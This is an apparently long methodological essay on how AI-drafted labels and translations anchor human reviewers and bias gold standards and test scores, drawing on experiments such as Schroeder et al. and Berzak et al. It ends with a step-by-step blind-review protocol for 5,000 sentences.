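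More strikingly, much of the error remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off, while counting the right answers would give the correct grade. With a colleague's harsh grade, the average teacher was still 1.4 points off, and with a colleague's lenient grade, 1.9. About half the error remained, even though the task only required counting to five. Some of this may reflect the teachers' own views on grading, since a kind teacher might give a weak student more than a 2 whatever the suggestion. A group that graded without any suggestion would have shown how much. But if most of the remaining error comes from the suggestion, hiding that a machine wrote the draft would not help much.

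Goulas and colleagues say the extra deference arose mainly because teachers saw the harsh AI grader as competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, and they rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both scenarios.

The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect on the others, but the groups' results overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Beck and colleagues also found that people under 35 accepted more wrong figures than older participants did.

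### When reviewers change drafts that were right

Reviewers can accept many wrong drafts and also reject many right ones. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used a decision aid that recommended one of two manoeuvres, left or right. They followed its advice 57% of the time when it was wrong and 75% of the time when it was right, so they could tell the difference only to some extent. By the break-even formula from earlier, an undercorrection rate of 57% and an overcorrection rate of 25% mean that participants would have done better to follow every recommendation unless more than about 36% were wrong.

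The experts in *EduPanel* were more discerning. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's correct ratings. If every disagreement led to a change in the data, and every change to a wrong rating corrected it, their review would reduce errors only when more than about 19% of the system's ratings were wrong. However, the experts did not always act on their disagreement. They could also revise their own ratings after seeing the system's, and did so in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. A project that records only changes to labels will therefore have no record of faults that reviewers noticed but did not correct.

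Distrust is often understandable. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans overall. A reviewer who finds the error "eventually" in the phone review may then rewrite the next ten translations even though they are fine.

Reviewers can also act on distrust more easily when the right answer is debatable. In the letter experiment, participants almost never overruled a correct box, because whether a T is centred has a clear answer. A suspicious reviewer reading a lukewarm restaurant review can easily find a reason to change the score.

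The finding that sceptics make better reviewers may not hold when most drafts are right. In the emissions experiment, people with less favourable views of AI caught more wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. They made fewer errors overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a far higher share than in most drafts from a current model. Suppose a sceptic misses 20% of wrong drafts and introduces errors into 15% of right ones, while an enthusiast misses 40% and introduces errors into 5%. On seven tables like those in the experiment, the sceptic makes 1.25 errors on average and the enthusiast 1.75. On 1,000 drafts of which 50 are wrong, the sceptic leaves about 153 errors in the data and the enthusiast about 68.

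## How far do drafts pull finished labels and test scores towards the model?

One annotator who gives the phone review a 3 instead of a 2 hardly changes a dataset. But people who see the same drafts tend to err in the same direction, so their errors can survive a majority vote and end up in the gold standard. To measure the effect on a whole dataset, researchers need a second set of labels that people made without drafts.

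### Five annotators, one set of suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* makes this comparison. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara hired 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations, mostly of quotes from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. The crowdworkers chose from 20 labels for things such as a speaker's reasons for getting vaccinated, and could give a quote several labels or none. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

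One group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw suggestions from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The first saw a list of "suggested tags" under the quote, the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggestions already highlighted as options on the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The team also repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston and different labels.

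The majority of the five people chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81 to 87% with them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28 and 38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the options.

People spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did about as well as the others on simple comprehension questions, so they probably hadn't stopped reading. But nearly everyone agreed on the answers to those questions, so the scores don't show how well people judged the difficult quotes.

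The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about vaccination. Reviewers gave the label for basing decisions on data to 4 of the 200 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with GPT-4's list. This moved it from the least common of three personal motivations to a tie for second. GPT-4 used the label only 12 times, according to the paper's appendix. If both counts are right, reviewers added it to at least seven quotes where GPT-4 had not suggested it. Perhaps seeing the label suggested gave them a broader idea of what it covers.

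### The effect on the F1 score

Schroeder and colleagues then tested the models against each set of majority labels as a gold standard. They scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the gold standard) and recall (the share of the gold standard's labels that the model also gave).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose experts label phone reviews without seeing the model's labels. They mark 50 as complaints about reliability, the model marks 60, and 30 reviews are in both sets. The model's precision is 30/60, its recall is 30/50, and its F1 is about 0.55. Now suppose the experts review the model's drafts instead, and accept 15 complaints that they would not have marked themselves. The gold standard now has 65 complaints, of which the model marked 45, so its F1 rises to 0.72 even though its answers haven't changed.

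In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels that people made alone and 0.79 against those they made with its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was scored against labels made with its own suggestions. For a label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A team that had only the assisted labels might conclude that the model hardly needed checking.

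Neither average is GPT-4's true accuracy, because the crowdworkers often disagreed with each other and someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. Some of the labels they accepted may have been improvements.

### Two parsers and three gold standards

An older experiment found the same effect with trained annotators and a task with stricter rules. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, employed five students studying linguistics as a main or second subject. The students had trained for two months and then annotated sentences together for five months. The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English.

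For each sentence, one student marked the word classes and grammatical links by hand, and a second reviewed the result. A third student reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. Nobody told the reviewers where a draft came from. This produced three gold standards for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the link and its type right.

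| Source of the drafts | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo parser | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG parser | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score equally well against the human-made standard, but each clearly outscores the other against the standard made from its own drafts. Each also scores higher against the standard made from the other parser's drafts than against the human-made one. The parsers shared some tendencies, and reviewers left those uncorrected too. A third parser with the same tendencies could therefore score too high even against a standard made without its drafts.

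These reviewers had to delete a mark beside a word to approve its labels. The researchers had added the mark to prevent passive approval.

The fifth student then ranked the conflicting labels without knowing their sources. When the labels differed on which words belong together, these judges preferred the human-made standard in 64% of its 444 disagreements with the Turbo-based one and 61% of its 435 disagreements with the RBG-based one. That share was highest, at 78 to 79%, where a reviewer had approved a link that only one parser gave, and fell to 58% where both parsers had given the same link.

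Turbo-based links lowered the quality of the gold standard less than they raised Turbo's score. Judges preferred the human-made link about 284 times and the Turbo-based one about 160 times, a net loss of 124 in nearly 7,000 words, or under 2%. Turbo's score for the same links rose by 4.6 points, so a gold standard that is only slightly worse can still give a misleading test result.

The human-made standard also began with a draft, written by another student, so the experiment compares human drafts with machine drafts but tests neither against blind annotation. The judges came from the same small group and may have preferred its habits. The parsers dated from the 2010s and were working on unfamiliar text, and a better system would leave fewer errors to approve.

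### Experts and a model's list of topics

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked unaided. The other two also had a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had labelled. The unaided pair ended up with 27 topics and the aided pair with 12. The aided experts mostly merged or removed the model's topics and rarely added their own.

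All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of them had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, including transport, civil society advocacy, and policing and surveillance. The experts firmly defended policing and surveillance as a topic, although it took up only a small part of the interviews. Each group had two people, so the gap between 27 and 12 may partly reflect who was in each group, but the absence of the five topics from GPT-4's list does not depend on how the groups were divided.

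In the second part, the experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%. By the formula above, F1 rose from about 0.50 to 0.75, nearly as much as among the crowdworkers. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was interrupted.

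Each transcript had one aided and one unaided reader, so differences between experts could explain part of the change. But in all four transcripts, the aided reader agreed more with the model than the unaided reader did. Four people are too few to show how strongly experts in general follow suggestions, but these four were clearly influenced despite their expertise.

### Why agreement stops being evidence

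When two people independently choose the same label, it is more likely to be right, because they would seldom make the same mistake by chance. If they both start from the same draft, they may agree on a wrong label because both missed the same error in the draft.

Suppose two experts label 10,000 reviews as positive or negative. In the first case, they work without drafts, their errors are independent, and each gets 95% right. In the second, they review the same drafts, 10% of which are wrong. Each independently misses half of the wrong drafts and changes none of the correct ones, so each again gets 95% right.

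| | Working blind | Reviewing the same drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,250 |
| They disagree | 950 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 250 |

Agreement rises from 90.5% to 95%, although neither expert is more accurate than before. The number of reviews that both experts get wrong rises tenfold, from 25 in the first dataset to 250 in the second. An adjudicator who sees only the disagreements won't find these errors, even if every decision they make is correct.

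The real difference is probably smaller, because people working blind also have trouble with the same difficult sentences. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labels from people and models, notes that a shared interface or the order of items can also push annotators towards the same answers. Several matching labels then contain fewer independent judgements than their number suggests.

Some researchers interpret higher agreement more favourably. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers marked normal and abnormal events in videos, with drafts for half of them. On a scale where 1 means identical annotations, agreement was 0.67 with drafts and 0.62 without. Both groups matched the consensus about equally (0.64 and 0.63), and the researchers concluded that the drafts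 had reduced noise without distorting anyone's judgement. But the consensus for each video came from six people, three of whom had seen the drafts. If the drafts had pulled those three towards the model, they would have pulled the consensus too, so this comparison could easily miss the effect.

Higher agreement can also mean that useful differences have disappeared, as may have happened with the housing comments described earlier. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) argues that even one expert's changes of mind are worth recording. In its data, an expert who annotated a text more than once divided it in much the same places each time but labelled the parts differently, partly because some parts could legitimately be read in more than one way. Showing the expert the same draft each time would probably hide much of that variation.

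### When the labels become a test

Suppose models A and B each label 1,000 reviews as positive or negative. Each model gets 100 wrong, and 40 of these errors are on the same reviews. A writes the drafts, and reviewers miss half of its errors, including half of the shared ones. The gold standard now contains 50 wrong labels.

A disagrees with this standard only on the 50 errors that the reviewers corrected, so it scores 95%. B gains 20 points out of 1,000 because the standard now contains 20 of its errors, but loses 30 where it was right and the standard has A's mistake, so it scores 89%. The models are equally accurate, but A appears six percentage points better. A model that made no mistakes would also score 95%.

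With two labels, B's score rises if it shares more than half of the errors that reviewers missed. This may be why both parsers did better on each other's standards. Language models also tend to give similar labels. In the New York data, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, well above either model's match with unaided people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also found that models agreed more with each other than with manual labels. A gold standard made from one model's drafts may therefore inflate the scores of several models, especially when a team compares them with unaided people.

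Post-edited translations can favour the system that drafted them in the same way. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) tested the extreme case, in which a model makes a translation test with no human reviewer. Each model came first on average in the test it had made. Human review should weaken this effect, but the experiments above suggest it won't remove it.

### When the labels become findings

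Researchers often care less about individual labels than about overall patterns, such as how many people mention a concern or whether one group is less satisfied than another. Egami and Shin (2026) warn in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that estimates of these patterns can be badly biased even when over 90% of a model's labels are right, because the errors tend to be related to what the researchers are studying.

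Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews from younger customers and 1,000 from older customers, and 30% of each group's reviews are negative. The model mistakes sarcastic complaints for praise. Younger customers write more of these complaints, so the model misses 100 of their negative reviews and 20 from older customers. Experts checking the labels correct half of these errors. Although 97% of the finished labels are then correct, 25% of younger customers' reviews are labelled negative, compared with 29% of older customers' reviews, when the true rates are equal.

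Statisticians can correct estimates based on a model's labels by having experts label a random sample. For a simple percentage, they take the model's figure for the whole dataset and add the difference between the experts' percentage and the model's in the sample. If the model labels 20% of younger customers' reviews as negative when the true share is 30%, experts who label the sample correctly without seeing the model's drafts will find about 10 points more, which corrects the figure to about 30%. If they see the drafts and miss half of the errors, they will find only about 5 points more, and the corrected figure will be about 25%.

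The method therefore inherits the reviewers' bias. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced one version, acknowledges that it depends on an accurate gold standard. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) points out that such methods usually treat human labels as correct, and adds a correction based on adjudicated cases. This correction helps only if the drafts did not influence the adjudicated labels.

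Egami and Shin's method combines at least three imperfect sets of labels and needs no gold standard. The labels' errors must be independent of one another once the analysis accounts for the true label and known features of the text. Labels from three reviewers who saw the same draft would not normally meet this condition unless the analysis also accounted for the draft.

The choice of drafting model can affect the findings too. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that in 96.3% of cases, researchers could reach a wrong conclusion by choosing a particular model and prompt. Limiting the choice to the best models reduced this to 66.5%. Human review, which those labels did not have, might correct some of the errors. But if reviewers follow the drafts, the findings will still partly depend on the model. Picking the model with the highest F1 may not help much, because *Are generative AI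 text annotations systematically biased?* found no significant overall link between a model's F1 and the bias in estimates based on its labels.

Drafts can also make a finding look more certain than it is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) proposes reporting a range when some texts have no single right label. If 300 of 1,000 comments are clearly negative and another 200 could reasonably be labelled negative or not, the share of negative comments lies between 30% and 50%. Annotators who hadn't seen a draft would disagree about many of the 200, which would alert the researchers to the ambiguity. If the model labels all 200 negative and reviewers accept that, the dataset shows 50% negative with hardly any disagreement.

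### When the labels train the next model

A model trained on reviewed drafts can learn the systematic errors that reviewers left in, such as the mislabelled past participles in Fort and Sagot's experiment. If that model then drafts the next dataset, it may repeat those errors.

The data can still improve over this cycle. Suppose a model gets 10% of its labels wrong. Reviewers can spot the errors in 6% of the labels, and each review corrects half of them. They never notice the errors in the other 4%, because they misunderstand the same rule as the model. If each new model repeats exactly the errors left in its training data, the error rate falls from 10% to 7% after the first review, 5.5% after the second and 4.75% after the third. But the share of errors that nobody notices rises from 40% to 84%.

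Real models would also make new mistakes and might not learn every old one. But the example shows why a falling correction rate is weak evidence that the drafts are nearly perfect. In the medieval Latin project described earlier, reviewers changed fewer words as the parser learned from their corrections. A team would see this decline if the parser was improving, but also if it was learning errors that the reviewers could not recognise.

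Lost variety can carry over in the same way. A model trained only on unanimous labels for lukewarm reviews is unlikely to learn that people disagree about such reviews, so its next drafts may present one reading as obvious.

### Could the pulled labels be better?

The most serious objection to this is that the model may be right. In that case, moving towards its answer improves the data, and labels that people made without the model are a poor standard for measuring bias. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* found that models catch things people miss.

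Nakamura and colleagues found considerable support for this objection. They had 13 language models and three PhD students (the researchers themselves) label 100 texts from each of 14 political science tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average agreement was 0.28, and those same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

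People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. In one task, clearer instructions raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than recent models did, which is a reason not to treat the unaided labels in Schroeder's experiment as the truth. But the students weren't trained on the tasks, and the researchers note that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Similar rates of agreement don't show that people and models make the same mistakes.

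Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, directly compared the quality of human and model labels. Three trained people and five language models labelled teachers' messages to an AI service, choosing from 72 labels. An education expert then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's answer 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

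Results varied widely between models and between labels. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons with people, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won 39.8%. On some labels, the people agreed with each other but the expert preferred the models. When people and models disagreed about whether a message involved planning an entire lesson, the expert supported the label 56% of the time if a model had applied it and 32% if a person had. For adapting work to different levels of ability, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people. These percentages come from a small number of cases and one expert's opinion, but they suggest that a draft could improve one label in a dataset and damage another.

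Better judgement by the models can't explain all of the pull towards their drafts. Berzak's reviewers moved towards whichever parser had written their draft. When reviewers accepted different answers from different parsers, at most one answer could be right, unless the rules allowed both. The New York experiment shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 and Llama each scored 0.79 against labels made with their own suggestions, but only 0.62 against each other. A quote could have several labels, so some of the differing suggestions may have been acceptable.

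### What would settle it

To test whether drafts make objective labels less accurate, a team needs answers that are independent of the drafts and their reviewers. If the label records whether a customer returned the phone, the company can check its own records. It can then use those records to score the raw drafts, the reviewed drafts and labels that other experts made without seeing the drafts. If the reviewed drafts are more accurate than the other experts' labels, the drafts' pull did not reduce accuracy overall. In the Czech experiment described earlier, which came close to this design, annotators were about equally accurate with and without drafts.

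A subjective label has no such record, so the team first has to decide what it wants to measure, because the same labels could pass a test of one thing and fail a test of another. Chew and Williams define the true label in these tasks as the one a chosen adjudication procedure would assign. If the company wants to know how customers felt, it can ask some of them. If researchers want to know how the public reads a comment, they can ask a new random sample of the public, without showing them drafts, and compare the spread of their answers with the dataset.

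If the aim is to apply a set of written rules, several experts could compare labels made with and without drafts, not knowing which are which. Berzak's judges did this for grammar. Liu's expert compared people with models, but didn't compare people who had seen drafts with people who hadn't. Schroeder and colleagues collected and released both kinds of label for the same 200 quotes, so other researchers could have experts judge whether the 15 extra quotes given the label for basing decisions on data deserved it.

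## How should a review be arranged so that errors are caught?

Seeing a draft biases people towards the model's answer, so the obvious remedy is to have experts answer first. This takes a few seconds for a sentiment score, but for a translation it means writing the whole text by hand, so the draft no longer saves any work. Every arrangement that makes experts' judgments more independent of the model also takes more of their time. Researchers have tested few of these arrangements on translations or sentiment labels, and much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as reading X-rays.

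### Deciding before seeing the draft

*WhoSaidIt*, a project at the language-learning company Duolingo, hid the model's answers until a person had decided. The team began with about 195,000 short texts that people had already labelled for attributes of the speaker, such as age group or diet. Language experts wrote more detailed guidelines with help from GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labelled part of the collection, and the team picked a subset to label again, taking about two texts on which the model disagreed with the old label for every one on which it agreed. One trained annotator per language labelled these texts without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then checked a random sample and some of the remaining disagreements with the model. The annotator's label stood if the case was still doubtful.

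The old human labels had a precision above 0.9 against the new labels for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall was often only about 0.5. The model had flagged some of the texts that people had missed, which is the best argument for using a model as a second reader.

People probably miss less than this in ordinary work, because the team chose texts where an error was likely. The label for adult speakers had also been widened to cover professional, financial and civic responsibilities, so some of the texts counted as missed were ones the earlier annotators had never been asked to mark. The reported figures are also not quite consistent. Recall was above 0.8 for the two gender labels, and at least one of them must also have had a precision above 0.9. Kappa between the old and new versions of that label should then be around 0.8, but the reported values are 0.23 for one gender label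 and 0.17 for the other. Since no group saw the model's answers first, we can't tell from this project how much hiding them helped.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared showing experts an AI system's answers from the start with showing them only after the experts had recorded a provisional answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings each one showed. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took about as long as the others. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its answers from the start improved their results only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes.

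Once they had answered, the radiologists rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed with them. Deciding first therefore keeps experts' judgement independent but leads them to ignore some good advice. A sensible solution, which the study didn't test, is to send the disagreement to someone who has no earlier answer to defend.

Experts who judge an item before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by that answer later. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had judged every image alone, but two weeks later they still moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates. Two weeks is long enough to forget an estimate, whereas the radiologists had just recorded theirs. In either case, the team should save the first answer separately, because the expert gave it without seeing the AI's.

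A quicker version is to show reviewers the source text before the draft without asking them for an answer. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing background information and a possibly misleading number. When they saw the number first, their estimates were on average 51% of the way from that number to the true value. When they saw the background first, the average was 68%. Seeing the background first helped, but the number still strongly influenced their estimates.

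### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as deciding before they see any advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared this step with two others in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice with reasons and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to either decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

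| | Right answers when the advice was wrong | Followed the wrong advice | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | – | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Advice with a forcing step | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing steps clearly helped when the advice was wrong, although people still did much worse than those who had no advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy on the items with good advice must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. If those rates held and only 10% of the advice were wrong, people would get about 66% right without a forcing step and 63% with one. The drop from 72% to 67% may be due to chance, but it is the same problem as with the sceptical reviewers described earlier.

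The three forcing steps worked about equally well, or the experiment was too small to show a difference. They differ a lot in the time they take. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 5,000 drafts takes nearly 42 hours, while scoring the sentiment before seeing the model's label takes less time and gives the team a blind label. People found the forced versions more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

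Another option is to ask reviewers a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written drafts along with the AI's plan for writing them. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Asking both kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. For the phone reviews, a similar question might be "Which word in the German could mean something else?" Nobody has tested that on translators, who might well stop thinking about the answer after a few hundred sentences.

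### Do warnings, confidence scores and reasons help?

Warning reviewers about anchoring takes almost no effort, but one study with expert annotators suggests that it has very little effect. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six analysts to mark which of 13 topics appeared in each part of 12 school improvement plans. Each analyst worked on some plans alone, some with a model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an explicit instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring.

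| | Agreement with the model | Agreement between analysts (kappa) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54.6% | 0.57 | 74 |
| Suggestions | 73.4% | 0.71 | 71 |
| Suggestions and a warning | 71.4% | 0.69 | 90 |

The suggestions had added 19 points, and the warning removed only 2 of them. The analysts also worked fastest when warned, which doesn't suggest that they were reading sceptically. But according to the paper, they did the warned plans last, so they may have been faster because of practice.

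Akter and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often analysts used each topic, and concluded that analysts did not rely on the suggestions significantly more than when working alone. The result doesn't establish this, because two analysts can each mark "attendance" in ten paragraphs without choosing the same ten. Analysts could therefore have shifted substantially towards the model's suggestions without changing the totals. The sample of 180 annotations may also have been too small to detect fairly large differences.

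Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested other additions to the screen on 400 people. Everyone first answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice came with a reminder to verify it, another's had the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and a third's hinted at the answer without stating it. These changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. Only the reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect, and people took significantly longer with the hints.

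In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which answers need rechecking.

In the meal experiment, people who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only its advice and reasons. Nobody got advice without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped or hurt. Until someone tests this on drafts, it seems safer to hide the model's reasons until the reviewer has chosen a label, and then use them to investigate disagreements.

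### One expert blind, one correcting, one deciding

The most thorough arrangement uses three people. One translates and scores the phone review from the German alone, another corrects the model's draft, and a third compares the results without knowing which is which. If the second person fails to correct the model's "eventually", the first person's translation will probably have "might" or "possibly" in the same place, so the third has a reason to check the German. Two people correcting the same draft could easily both miss the error.

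One person translates everything by hand and two others add their time, so this takes more work than hand translation alone and makes sense only for part of a dataset. The Czech grammar project described earlier used a similar arrangement to produce its answer key. None of the experiments discussed here compares this arrangement with having two people correct the same draft, so the case for it is inferred from the experiments on anchoring.

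*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on combining experts' judgements. Three experts judged whether model-written explanations of patterns inside a language model fitted those patterns. Each judged part of the set by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The researchers scored the results against a reference set that one of them had labelled with an AI model's help. The average F1 was 0.37 to 0.41 for individual experts, 0.50 to 0.54 for pairs, and 0.62 for all three together.

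Most of this gain came from pooling the experts' work rather than settling their disagreements. Pooling replaced many of the classifier's guesses with handmade labels, for a net gain of 158 correct labels. Majority voting on the 33 items that more than one expert had judged changed 21 labels, for a net gain of 9. The experts voted without discussing the items, so the study can't show what discussion would add. For a team with limited time, the results suggest that having three people read different sentences may improve the data more than having them vote on the same ones.

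The same study provides a little evidence that experts should judge the examples before seeing the models' answers. One expert read what the models agreed on before looking at the examples, and later reversed three labels. The other two formed their own view first and showed no such pattern.

The school-plan analysts did discuss their work when they drew up the list of topics. The two who worked without a model's list found 15 topics. The two with the list found 8, and the two with the list and a warning found 11, of which 7 matched the model's. All six then met for an hour and agreed on 13 topics, including 5 that the model had missed, such as attendance. Akter and colleagues credit the discussion, but the missing topics may have come from the two analysts who had never seen the model's list. A discussion among people who have all seen the same draft might not recover what the draft left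 out.

### Approval should be a decision

On the radiologists' form, every finding started at "no". Anyone who skipped a finding therefore recorded it as absent, and since only 7% of the findings were present, the default was right 93% of the time. A sentiment form on which every feature starts as "not mentioned" has the same weakness. A better form starts with nothing selected and requires an answer for each feature that matters. Requiring answers for 33 features on 40 texts would mean 1,320 choices, so the list of required features should be short.

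Requiring reviewers to approve each item explicitly prevents them from skipping any, but not from agreeing too easily. The grammar students in Berzak's experiment had to delete a mark to approve each word, and their labels still moved towards the parser's.

Accepting should also take about as much effort as objecting. When Beck and colleagues made people type a corrected value, people objected less often to both right and wrong figures. Effort is easy to balance for sentiment scores, because reviewers can enter a number every time, whether or not they agree with the draft. It can't be equal for translations, but reviewers can flag a doubtful phrase with one click and leave the rewriting for later. Easy flagging will also produce more false alarms, so somebody has to be able to dismiss a flag before the text changes.

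Counting edits won't show whether these arrangements catch errors. In *ROBoto2* (2025), a system for assessing clinical trials, experts could change anything in the model's output, and the researchers recorded every change. They acknowledge that seeing the output may have influenced the experts, but they did not measure this effect.

### What should the second reviewer know?

*Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) describes detailed rules for second reviewers. For this dataset, people translated conversations from English into the Arabic dialects of 13 countries, with limited use of AI tools. A second person from the same country checked each line for meaning, dialect, level of formality, the gender of the speaker and addressee, punctuation, and loanwords. The reviewer then marked the line as "accept", "minor edit" or "major issue". Lines with a major issue went back to the translator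 or to the head of the country team. Reviewers who spoke a different regional dialect from the translator could correct only mechanical errors, so that they did not replace good local wording with their own.

Translators could also reject the English source. One skipped a conversation that placed a pilgrimage to Mecca in Medina. Every review form should have this option, because without it a translator must either repeat the mistake or quietly rewrite the source.

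Reviewers accepted 68.4% of the lines, made minor edits to 30.6% and found major issues in 1%. When two people reviewed the same line separately, they made the same decision 68.2% of the time, not far above the rate of about 56% expected if they had chosen at random in those proportions. The edited lines changed by an average of 17% of their characters, or roughly two words in an average line. That is more than I would expect from correcting punctuation and typing errors, so some reviewers were probably rewording. The three decisions are useful for routing problems, but a single reviewer's "accept" is fairly weak evidence that a line is right.

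El Mekki and colleagues' reviewers were checking human translations. When the text began as a machine draft, I expect visible edits to cause an extra problem, because they draw the second reviewer's attention to the words the first reviewer changed, while the errors the first reviewer missed are in the unchanged words.

 

Showing only the German and the finished English avoids this. The second reading takes longer because the reviewer has to read every word. No experiment discussed here has measured the benefit.

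A second reader can also help a great deal before the main review begins. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) built a training set of about 500,000 examples in five languages, partly by machine translation. For each language, a linguist wrote the instructions for the model, and a different reviewer judged the first batch blind. The team revised the instructions or changed the model until the reviewer was satisfied. Afterwards, two people independently graded 50 or 60 examples per language from most of the component datasets, and their agreement score was at least 0.87 throughout. The team did not compare this process with one that lacked the early check, but the reasoning behind the check is convincing. If a reviewer finds *eventuell* translated as "eventually" in the first hundred drafts, one new line in the instructions may prevent the same mistake in thousands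 of others.

### Several drafts, or none selected

Comparing drafts from different systems can help a reviewer notice an error that looks fine in a single draft. A reviewer who sees "Will eventually send it back" beside "Might return it" has an obvious reason to check the German. But the reviewer also has more to read, which becomes a burden with nine drafts per sentence, as in the French project described earlier. Two systems can also make the same mistake, and the reviewer may then trust it because the drafts agree. None of the studies described here has isolated how showing reviewers several drafts instead of one affects the number of errors they miss.

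If a screen shows several drafts, they should appear in random order, without system names or quality scores. For labels, no option should be preselected. This solves only part of the problem, because even the plain list of suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* strongly affected the labels annotators chose.

### A protocol for 5,000 sentences

Suppose the phone company has 5,000 German sentences, each with a draft translation and a draft score from 1 to 5. It employs two experts, Anna and Ben, who know both languages and the scoring rules, and a senior translator, Clara, who settles disagreements. Anna and Ben each take half of the sentences in random order and start every session with a few calibration reviews.

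| Step | What the person sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ben checks 100 drafts made with Anna's instructions for the model, and Anna revises the instructions until the drafts are good enough | German and drafts | Judgement |
| 2. Anna or Ben scores each sentence | German only, with no score selected | Experiments on other tasks |
| 3. The same person corrects the translation | German and draft, without confidence scores or reasons | Judgement, with some experimental support |
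| 4. The other expert translates and scores 500 random sentences | German only | Experiments support working blind; the 10% share is judgement |
| 5. The other expert reads 450 more finished translations | German and final English, with no edits marked | Judgement |
| 6. Clara settles disagreements | The competing versions in random order, without names | Judgement |

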